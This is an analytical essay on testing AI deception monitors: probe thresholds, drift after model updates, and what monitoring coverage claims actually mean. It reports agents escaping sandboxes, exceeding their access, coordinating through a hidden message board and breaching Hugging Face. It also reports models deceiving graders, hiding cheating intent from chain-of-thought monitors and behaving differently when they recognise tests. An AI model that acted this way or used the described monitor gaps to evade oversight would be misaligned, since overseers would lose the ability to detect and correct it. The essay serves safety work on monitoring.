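With a 10 percent budget, the last-token monitor caught 20 of 38 but raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 tasks with at least one safe attempt, or 18.7 percent. The combined monitor raised them on 15, or 20 percent. Calibration on 100 tasks had given 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below 8.9 percent. If the test tasks had come from the same population as the calibration tasks, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 percent. The calculation was sound, but the test used different user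 tasks from the same benchmark, and live traffic would probably differ more.

An average over all tasks can also hide which tasks trigger the alarms. With a 5 percent budget, the text monitor's false positive rate was 2.7 percent overall and 14.3 percent on the Slack tasks, which accounted for every false alarm and every detection. A company whose agents mostly use Slack would see false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

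Results also depended heavily on the number of attempts. When Gao recalibrated for one attempt per task with a 10 percent budget, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5 to 94 percent depending on which of the ten attempts he used. An operator whose agent tries each task once should therefore not rely on the ten-attempt result or any one of these single-attempt rates.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor failed at an earlier stage. The test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but calibration had only 23 independent task templates without a failure. A 10 percent budget requires at least 29, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

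The study is good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't make a monitor usable as an alarm, but weaker evidence about how often activation monitors fail. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests both used one layer of one small model. The AgentDojo test covered a single type of attack and had 38 positive tasks, two short of its minimum. Gao did not choose the settings at random or measure the cost of reviewing or blocking anything. Larger models might represent these targets more clearly. None of the targets is a cognitive state, but a monitor for deception would have to meet the same requirements, and its labels would be harder to get.

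### Gemini probes on unfamiliar traffic

The same problem of transferring a threshold to different data arises in a production system, Google's probes for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on traffic that differed from the training and validation data. Because attacks are very rare, they counted a one-point rise in the false positive rate on ordinary traffic as much as a ten-point rise in the rate of missed attacks.

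The long test prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. In the attack prompts, the researchers placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the final block of code. They also tested conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to get past the monitor.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
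|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Sliding-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

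The linear probe missed 13.7 percent of short attacks and almost every long one. An operator who watched only its false alarms would not have noticed the problem, because false alarms were less common on long prompts than on short ones.

The 20-head MultiMax probe, by contrast, missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1 percent of long ordinary prompts, compared with 1.1 percent of short ones. Its threshold suited short prompts but was far too low for long ones. This is probably the repetition problem again, because a probe that relies on maxima has 900,000 chances to score a harmless token as suspicious in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

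Google's researchers designed new architectures in response and chose the sliding-window probe for further experiments. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on such prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. They also trained each architecture from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but this helped much less than choosing a better architecture.

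No classifier was best on every kind of traffic. The sliding-window probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of rewritten attacks, and it flagged 11.5 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another probe missed only 5.4 percent of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4 percent of the harmless conversations. Google's cascade sends a request to the language model only when the probe's score is uncertain, so a rewritten attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the model.

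An operator can test a threshold before relying on it, without building a new architecture, by dividing live traffic by length, language and type of task and measuring the false alarm rate in each group. She doesn't need labelled attacks for this, because almost all ordinary traffic is innocent, so a group in which the monitor flags 82 percent will stand out. Groups in which the monitor misses nearly all attacks are harder to find, because the alarms don't reveal them.

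### Estimating misses from unflagged runs

The most direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to review a random sample of the runs it did not flag, as OpenAI does with its 5 percent sample. If a reviewer finds 2 deceptive runs in a 5 percent sample, the best estimate for all unflagged runs is 2/0.05, or 40.

An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 to about 140 missed cases. If the monitor's alarms led to 80 confirmed cases in the same period, the point estimate of 40 missed cases means it caught 80 of 120, or 67 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 93 percent. The company could report that the monitor misses some deception, but not yet whether it misses a little or most of it. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting rare failures may require prolonged observation. Even if the company found no cases, some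 could still exist, though a large enough sample can put an upper limit on the number.

A low sampling rate can miss rare cases entirely. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed part of its internal traffic only through a 0.2 percent sample, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic. If 40 misbehaving runs are spread through such traffic, a 0.2 percent sample has a 92 percent chance of missing all of them, compared with 13 percent for a 5 percent sample.

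If reviewing more runs is too expensive, the engineer can choose them more carefully. Suppose a million runs are unflagged. Reviewing half of the 20,000 that scored closest to the threshold and 4 percent of the rest takes slightly less work than reviewing 5 percent of them all. In her estimate, each deceptive run she finds near the threshold then counts as 2, and each one she finds among the rest counts as 25. This makes the estimate more precise if deceptive runs tend to score just below the threshold. She still has to sample low-scoring runs, because the linear Gemini probe gave low scores to almost all the long attacks.

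The reviewer's errors can raise or lower the estimate. A reviewer with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 500 runs in a sample of 50,000, far more than the 2 real cases, so someone has to investigate each flag before counting it. If the reviewer recognises only 80 percent of the deceptive runs it reads, the estimate rises from 40 unflagged deceptive runs to 2/(0.05 × 0.8), or 50.

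This correction might not change the estimated detection rate. If the reviewer also misses a fifth of the deceptive runs that the probe flags, the 80 confirmed cases become 100, and the probe has caught 100 of 150, which is still 67 percent. But the deception that a probe misses may well be harder for a reviewer to recognise too. For example, both might catch a flat lie but miss a subtly misleading omission. If so, the true detection rate is lower than 67 percent.

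An operator can estimate what the reviewer misses by having people or a stronger model reread some of the runs it cleared, or by planting cases with known answers. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, according to Diario TI. Such tests are especially important for the frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic that NDTV Profit says skip the probes, because the 5 percent sample covers only what the probes let through. But a reviewer that catches 80 percent of planted lies may catch far fewer of the lies a model devises for itself, and a random sample can't correct for deception that no available reviewer recognises.

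## Rechecking the inference when the model changes

So far the travel company's engineer has worked with a single model. She trained the probe on its activations, steered the model, and fixed a threshold using its honest conversations. Then the developer releases a new version, and the company switches its chatbot to it. The probe still returns a score for every conversation, but a score of 3 from the new model may not mean what it meant before.

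### What has to stay the same

Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups of people. If an anxiety questionnaire gives higher scores in one country than in another, the people there may be more anxious, or the translator may have made the questions easier to agree with. A test has measurement invariance if its items measure the same thing in every group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, calls measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups.

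The usual model of a test score is

x = τ + λξ + ε.

Here ξ is the amount of the attribute, the loading λ is how steeply the score rises with it, the intercept τ is the score at ξ = 0, and ε is noise. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in both groups, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. The supplement to *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, explains that researchers need scalar invariance before they can compare group averages.

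A monitor with a fixed threshold needs equal intercepts before and after the update, unlike one that only ranks conversations. Suppose the old model's honest conversations have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. After the update, every score s becomes 1 + 1.3s. The conversations keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold now flags every honest conversation whose old score would have been above 1.02, which is about 15 percent of them.

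*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance for comparisons between people and language models, or between model architectures, but treats a comparison of versions of one model as a question of reliability and stability. That may be enough for a researcher who repeats a survey. But an operator who keeps the same threshold after an update assumes scalar invariance, meaning that both versions' scores lie on the same scale.

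A change of scale is less serious than a change in what is being measured, because the engineer can correct it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. For example, the old chatbot might hedge about a departure time only when the timetable is ambiguous, while the new one hedges about all travel advice because its developer trained it to be cautious. Setting a new threshold would not make the new chatbot's hedging a measure of uncertainty.

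### When a probe goes stale

Real updates can do as much damage as the invented one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. In 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by half or more in 1. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an engineer who rechecked only that would have missed the problem. Changes this large in the false positive rate occurred in 8 of the first 9 comparisons and 3 of the other 9, but the two groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the results don't show which updates are safest.

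Most of the damage came from the scores shifting and stretching, as in the example. The new mean and spread of the scores for harmless prompts explained the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 percent of 63 cases, but in only 77.3 percent of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially. An engineer can therefore catch most such failures without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. This check flagged 91.8 percent of the damaging changes in the first group and cleared 89.8 percent of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9 percent of the damaging changes.

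Recalibrating the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target, but it does not restore the probe's ability to detect harmful prompts. If the probe could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the new threshold would still flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, but it would catch only about 1 percent of harmful ones.

Sometimes the ranking fails too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four targets on two open models and tested them after various updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method, and left the AUROC below 0.70 in about 14 percent. Across all updates, probes for private information had a large drop in 57 percent of cases, compared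 with 8 percent for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

A probe can miss many more cases even when its AUROC drops only slightly. The AUROC of Duan's probes for high-stakes conversations fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reported a more encouraging result. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on a reasoning model's outputs and one trained to follow instructions. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees,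 but a probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so part of the rotation may not have affected it. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe on the new model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, so both studies found that this distinction survives updates well, but that doesn't show that a deception probe would survive them too. Tsatsos's thresholds were also less stable than his rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmful-sounding but harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the models trained on reasoning.

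When a frozen probe fails, training a new one on the updated model shows whether the information is still there. Duan's retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal without erasing it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding task, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss may reflect information that the model lost or that a linear probe could no longer read.

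An easier repair is realignment. The engineer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and realignment restored them in all nine cases tested. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, and realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in his test. But Shire and Kim found that one common form of realignment left the false positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 of their tests, so the engineer still has to set the threshold again.

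A probe can also pass all these checks while the model starts to use the information differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could read from six open models with the models' answers, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes were at or near perfect at both stages in identifying whether negated statements were true. Before this training, several of the models failed to use this information in their answers, and the training corrected them.

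In another experiment, Laubrock trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled examples to judge whether a person or an AI had written a news text. Its judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while results from probes on the text itself changed little. An operator who monitors a model by asking it questions should therefore expect a small amount of training to change what its answers mean, and in some settings to reverse it. An operator who uses a probe has to repeat the steering tests after training, because an unchanged AUROC does not show that the model still uses the representation.

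### When training changes what the signal reveals

In these studies the probe became unreliable as a side effect, but training can also target the monitored signal directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to score lower on a probe for harmful answers. When the probe stayed fixed, its score fell but the harmful answers continued. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common, and a newly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers about as well as before. After such training, a low score on the old probe is not evidence of better behaviour.

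OpenAI had a similar experience with written reasoning. Its 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, when reading a more capable model's chain of thought, detected reward hacking in coding runs much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. When OpenAI then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model being trained learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. This is the main reason developers now try to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought.

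In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let the language models grading some reinforcement learning runs for recent models see the chain of thought. It found the error with a new system that scans past training for such mistakes. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small, and it shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

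Redwood Research assumes that graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs and that this changed at most 1 percent of the scores in those runs, so at most 0.015 percent of the training was affected. Redwood also guesses that the whole process used ten trillion tokens, in which case even 0.015 percent would be 1.5 billion tokens. That is possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how fast such training damages monitorability.

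As part of its evidence, OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. This rules out a large effect of access on the grades, but not a small one. If two graders without access already disagree in 3 percent of cases, an extra 1 percent would go unnoticed. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, most of which had more affected samples than any released model, and several properties of the reasoning text did not change. Redwood would have liked the same test on rarer properties, such as how often a model mentions a goal its developers would object to.

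Redwood concluded that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern it would otherwise have had. It estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the grading had taught the models to leave out such goals. Even if it had, Redwood expected most attempts at damaging actions to show up in the reasoning. The accident therefore weakens claims about a model's goals more than claims about its actions. Redwood also said that the public evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the worst about OpenAI.

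Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to preserve what it reveals. Redwood notes that developers train new models partly on older models' outputs, so a new model could inherit reasoning that reveals less. Rewarding only the final answer can also change the reasoning that precedes it. According to Redwood's review, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models.

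OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. The overview does not quantify the decline. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the more detailed system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's for most output lengths. Full-context monitors read the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so the decline also affects monitors that do not rely on reasoning alone.

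The same overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, but the fall in monitorability makes it hard to interpret. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 percent of them, Sol would get 80 flags. If Astra got 40 flags, it would have misbehaved in 50 tasks at the same detection rate, but in 100 tasks, as many as Sol, if the rate had fallen to 40 percent. Astra also did better on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so some of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI would need the monitor's detection rate for each model, measured on incidents confirmed without the monitor.

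Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had expected a decline of this kind in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May 2026. They examined five sources of evidence about models: behaviour, chains of thought, activations and circuits, memory, and training for honesty. They concluded from 25 expert interviews, a literature review and their own analysis that the properties current oversight relies on are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, design systems so that people can still oversee them, and develop other methods as fallbacks. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than measurement, but Astra's chain of thought changed in the expected direction within four months.

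### When the model recognises a test

A monitor that works in tests can also fail in deployment because the model behaves differently in the two settings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. OpenAI found that metagaming, or reasoning about the test instead of the task, increased during ordinary capabilities training in o3 and newer models, in games as well as in alignment tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will reason about a test the way its predecessor did.

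OpenAI found in December 2026 that metagaming models respected warnings more often in production than in tests. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for helps explain the gap. For example, a model that thinks a blocked action is a test of persistence might push past a warning it would respect in real work. An engineer who sees signs of test awareness therefore can't assume that the test made the model look safer than it is, and she can't correct for the gap without measuring it.

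The gap affects a monitor as well as the model's reputation. If the deceptive cases in a validation set come from a model that treated the test as a game, the probe may have learned to detect game-playing rather than deception. A new version that recognises the tests more often will produce more of these cases, and the probe's AUROC on the test set might even rise.

Using real conversations reduces the problem. OpenAI removes identifying details from production conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded responses, so the test can continue when the new agent does something the old one didn't. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI used this approach to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show various kinds of behaviour after release.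 Where the rate changed by more than half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 categories, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Replayed conversations did better in this comparison, though the sample is small. An agent may still realise that the setting is artificial if it notices an inconsistent tool response.

### A recheck procedure

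The recheck starts before the update, with a fixed set of anchor cases that the engineer runs on every version. For the travel chatbot, the set should include honest conversations from each main kind of traffic, confirmed deceptive ones, minimal pairs, and cases of the states most easily confused with deception, such as honest mistakes and role play. She stores the old model's activations and scores with the cases, because the old model may not be available later.

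She needs two kinds of anchor. The first is a complete transcript, which tests whether the probe still responds to the same material. It can't test whether the probe detects deception by the new model because, as with prefilled answers, the new model is not lying when it reads the old one's lie. The second is a transcript that stops just before the reply, so that the new model writes its own. She can use it to test whether the probe detects the new model's deception, but she needs to label the new replies, because the new model may tell the truth where the old one lied.

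The engineer then scores each anchor with both versions and looks at the cases where the result changed. Suppose the old version's alarm caught 80 of 100 deceptive anchors and the new one's catches 74, missing nine that the old one caught and catching three that it missed. A difference this small could easily be chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 13. If the company decided beforehand that it could accept a loss of 10 points, the result is inconclusive and the engineer needs more cases. Counting an inconclusive result as a pass would let a company pass every recheck by using very few anchors.

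How much to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Minimum recheck |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | False alarms on honest anchors at the locked threshold; ranking on the labelled ones |
| Fine-tuning, or a new version of the model | All anchors in both forms, the threshold, and the steering tests |
| Training in which a grader or reward used the monitored signal | All of the above, plus new cases that someone confirmed without the monitor |
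| New system prompt, tools or memory | Anchors with replies written under the new conditions, and the threshold |
| New model or instructions behind a reviewer | All stored transcripts, scored by both reviewers |
| No known change | Honest anchors at regular intervals |

Duan recommends that fine-tuning trigger revalidation by default. Quantisation gets a lighter check because it rarely damaged the ranking in his tests, but he did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold, so the engineer should measure them. The last row is for companies that rent a model, whose supplier may update it without telling them. If honest anchors that always scored around 0.3 start to score around 1.2, something has changed, even if the supplier's release notes don't mention it. A company without access to activations can make the same comparison with a reviewer's scores. Developers can help by publishing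 results on a fixed set of tests for each version. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI has begun to do this with its monitorability suite, including results for models as old as o3.

A validation result should also have an expiry date. Choosing the date takes judgment, but the supplier's usual release interval is a reasonable guide. If new versions usually arrive every ten weeks, a ten-week limit keeps the company from relying for long on evidence from a model it no longer runs. After that date, an alarm is still a good reason to read a transcript, but the company should not treat the absence of alarms as evidence until it has repeated the tests. OpenAI notes that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the engineer should also replace some anchors at each recheck and run the old and new ones side by side once.

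Even if the AUROC is unchanged, she needs four other results before she can say that the inference still holds. The locked threshold has to stay within its budget on fresh honest conversations. Detection of the new model's own lies has to stay within the margin that the company set in advance. Honest mistakes and role play still have to score low. Steering along the probe's direction still has to change what the chatbot tells customers more than steering along an unrelated direction does. If only the threshold fails, she can reset it. If the ranking fails but a new probe works, she can replace the old probe and repeat the other tests. If the steering effect has disappeared, the company may still have a useful detector of false departure times, but it no longer has evidence that the detector measures something that affects what the chatbot says.

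## Writing a claim about coverage

The travel company now has a probe that passed its tests, a threshold that holds, and a plan for rechecking both. It still wants to tell customers, "We monitor every conversation and would know if the model were deceiving users." The first half of that sentence is a claim about coverage, a word that people use in at least five ways.

| Kind of coverage | What the company has to state | Example |
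|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The share of conversations that the monitor scored, and the total | 85 percent of all conversations in November |
| Signals | What the monitor reads | Activations and replies, but not later complaints |
| Forms of the state | The kinds of deception used to test it | False departure times, but not misleading omissions |
| Models and settings | Versions, system prompts, tools and places of use | Version 4 on the website, but not in partner apps |
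| Delay | The time from a reply to its review and to any action | Up to a day |

Suppose the monitor scores 85 percent of conversations and catches 60 percent of the false departure times in them. If false departure times are equally common in the conversations it doesn't score, it catches 51 percent of them overall. If they make up only half of the chatbot's deception, and the monitor misses every other kind, it catches about 26 percent of the total. The company could truthfully call any of these four figures its coverage. If staff read the alarms a day later, the deceived customers will already have missed their trains, so the monitor prevents none of the harm.

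### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's monitoring shows how much these kinds of coverage can differ. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a timeline of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents mainly responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that agents could reach from their sandboxes. On 26 May, an agent used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Late that month, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

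A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

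By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access. On 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover this came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they can exploit faults in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its customers' systems have. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running either. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes preliminary tests of auto-review, a production safeguard in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permission. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. None of the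 observed tampering altered the logs OpenAI's monitors use.

A reader of those logs would therefore have had plenty of evidence, but coverage of the setting was missing. OpenAI could have described its production safeguards accurately and in detail before July without revealing anything about the runs in which the incident began.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters draws the more pessimistic lesson that monitoring the chain of thought offers little practical protection. He argues that finding misconduct in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. OpenAI later searched millions of past runs, but this is weak evidence against him because it had improved the search with hindsight. The live case in September, when monitors flagged another escape within 15 minutes, is stronger evidence, although it is a single case. Better detection would not solve the problem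 seen in June, when staff received an alert, looked into it and let the evaluation continue. A company that reports its delay should therefore count the time until someone acts as well as the time until an alert.

### METR's estimate and OpenAI's wider scope

METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated that 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the estimate covered only agents' internal traffic through the Responses API, one of the interfaces through which software calls OpenAI's models, and METR considered it substantially uncertain in both directions.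 For internal traffic from the coding agent Codex, the figure was 99.2 percent.

Eligible traffic is traffic that the system was supposed to monitor. METR estimated that between May and July, OpenAI probably failed to monitor about 10 percent of eligible Codex traffic, because the monitor skipped the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work. If this estimate and the estimate that 99.2 percent of traffic was eligible are both right, OpenAI monitored about 89 percent of traffic (0.992 × 0.90). A company that published only the 99.2 percent would give readers the impression that 0.8 percent went unmonitored, rather than about 11 percent. Percentages of Codex or API traffic also leave out reinforcement learning runs, which the monitor did not cover at the start of the review, although an agent left the first note on the message board during such a run.

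METR and Redwood also found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring, and OpenAI replied that the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards.

On 29 October, OpenAI described a wider scope for its monitoring. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors most workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* shortens this to all frontier training runs and evaluations, along with internal Codex use. It omits the word "most", so its readers can't tell that some workloads are not monitored.

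OpenAI monitors customers' traffic differently. A version of the system covers customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only through the Responses API, not Chat Completions. It may have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data. It can pause a conversation or alert a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. The claim "We monitor this model" could therefore be true whether or not anyone at OpenAI will look at a serious alarm.

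In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the expanded system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, but how early that is depends on when the incident is taken to have started. OpenAI's timeline puts the first unintended internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, so the 30 hours apparently run from an escape during the July evaluations. Given the June alert, it would be optimistic to assume that an earlier alarm would have stopped the agents. The replay supports the claim that OpenAI would now get a warning. To claim that it would prevent the breach, OpenAI would also need evidence of how its staff or automatic controls respond to such a warning.

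### Which statements conflict

Only two of these public statements clearly contradict each other. METR's summary first reported OpenAI's assurance that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and several news outlets repeated this. According to Diario TI, METR corrected it on 29 October because one fix was still in progress.

METR's estimate of 75 to 94 percent and the much wider scope OpenAI reported in October can both be correct. OpenAI was describing a later system than the one METR assessed, which was the system as it stood on or before 21 July. It also listed kinds of work rather than estimating a share of API traffic, as METR did, and the two used slightly different cutoffs between models. We can't conclude from them that OpenAI exaggerated, or that its coverage rose by a particular number of points. OpenAI may have monitored all internal Codex traffic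 in October if it closed the gaps METR found in July. An outside estimate of the later system using METR's denominator would settle this, but METR and Redwood did not assess the later changes.

The reported detection dates also differ because they refer to different events. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, while OpenAI's timeline says suspicious activity was detected on 19 July. The May observation concerned an escape during training, and the July alert led to the discovery of a much larger intrusion. A company that reports how quickly it detected something should say which event it detected and who learned of it.

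### What silence shows

The second half of the travel company's sentence, that it "would know", treats the absence of detected deception as evidence that there was none. Suppose its chatbot has a million conversations in November. The monitor scores 85 percent of them, and staff investigate every alarm and find no deception. In tests, the monitor and staff together had a true positive rate, or sensitivity, of 60 percent.

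Let r be the share of the covered conversations that are deceptive, n their number and s the sensitivity. Each covered conversation then has a probability of rs of becoming a confirmed case, and the probability that none does is (1 − rs)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which finding nothing would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − rs)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/(ns).

Here n is 850,000 and s is 0.6, so r is at most about 1 in 170,000. At that rate, we would expect about 5 of the covered conversations to be deceptive. The table shows how the conclusion from zero detections changes with sensitivity.

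| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the rate | Expected deceptive conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 255,000 | 3 or 4 |
| 60% | 1 in 170,000 | 5 |
| 5% | 1 in 14,000 | 60 |
| 0% | None | Any number up to 850,000 |

The company can't tell which row it is in from the absence of detected incidents. It needs a separate estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, which might be only 5 percent for subtle lies even if the monitor works well on blatant ones. So "no incidents in 850,000 monitored conversations" means very little without a detection rate. Even a good detection rate supports the bound only under several assumptions.

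- The measured sensitivity is accurate. If the 60 percent comes from catching 6 of 10 test cases, the true figure could be as low as 30 percent, which would double the bound to 1 in 85,000. A larger test would narrow this range.
- Live deception is as easy to catch as the test cases, which planted lies alone can't establish.
- Deceptive conversations occur independently. The agents in the Hugging Face incident copied one another, and a single bad instruction could make a chatbot mislead a hundred customers in the same way. If deception came in groups of 100, and the monitor either caught or missed a whole group, the bound would be 5 groups, or 500 conversations, which is 1 in 1,700.
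- The monitor really scored all 850,000 conversations, and staff did not dismiss a true alarm.

The bound implies nothing about the other 150,000 conversations, because the monitor's output would have been the same even if all of them had been deceptive. To extend the bound to them, the company has to assume something about why they were not monitored. If a server dropped conversations at random, the same rate should apply, and the company should expect at most about one deceptive conversation among them. But there is no reason to expect the same rate if they all took place in a partner's app with a different system prompt.

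An engineer who can't rule out a difference can state how large a difference she has allowed for. If deception is at most k times as common in the uncovered conversations, the bound for all million is the covered bound multiplied by 0.85 + 0.15k. With k at 10, it is about 1 in 72,000, and with k at 100, about 1 in 11,000. A model's behavior can differ by a factor of 100 between settings. OpenAI's technical report describes an evaluation, made after the incident, in which the same models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

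### What monitoring cannot certify

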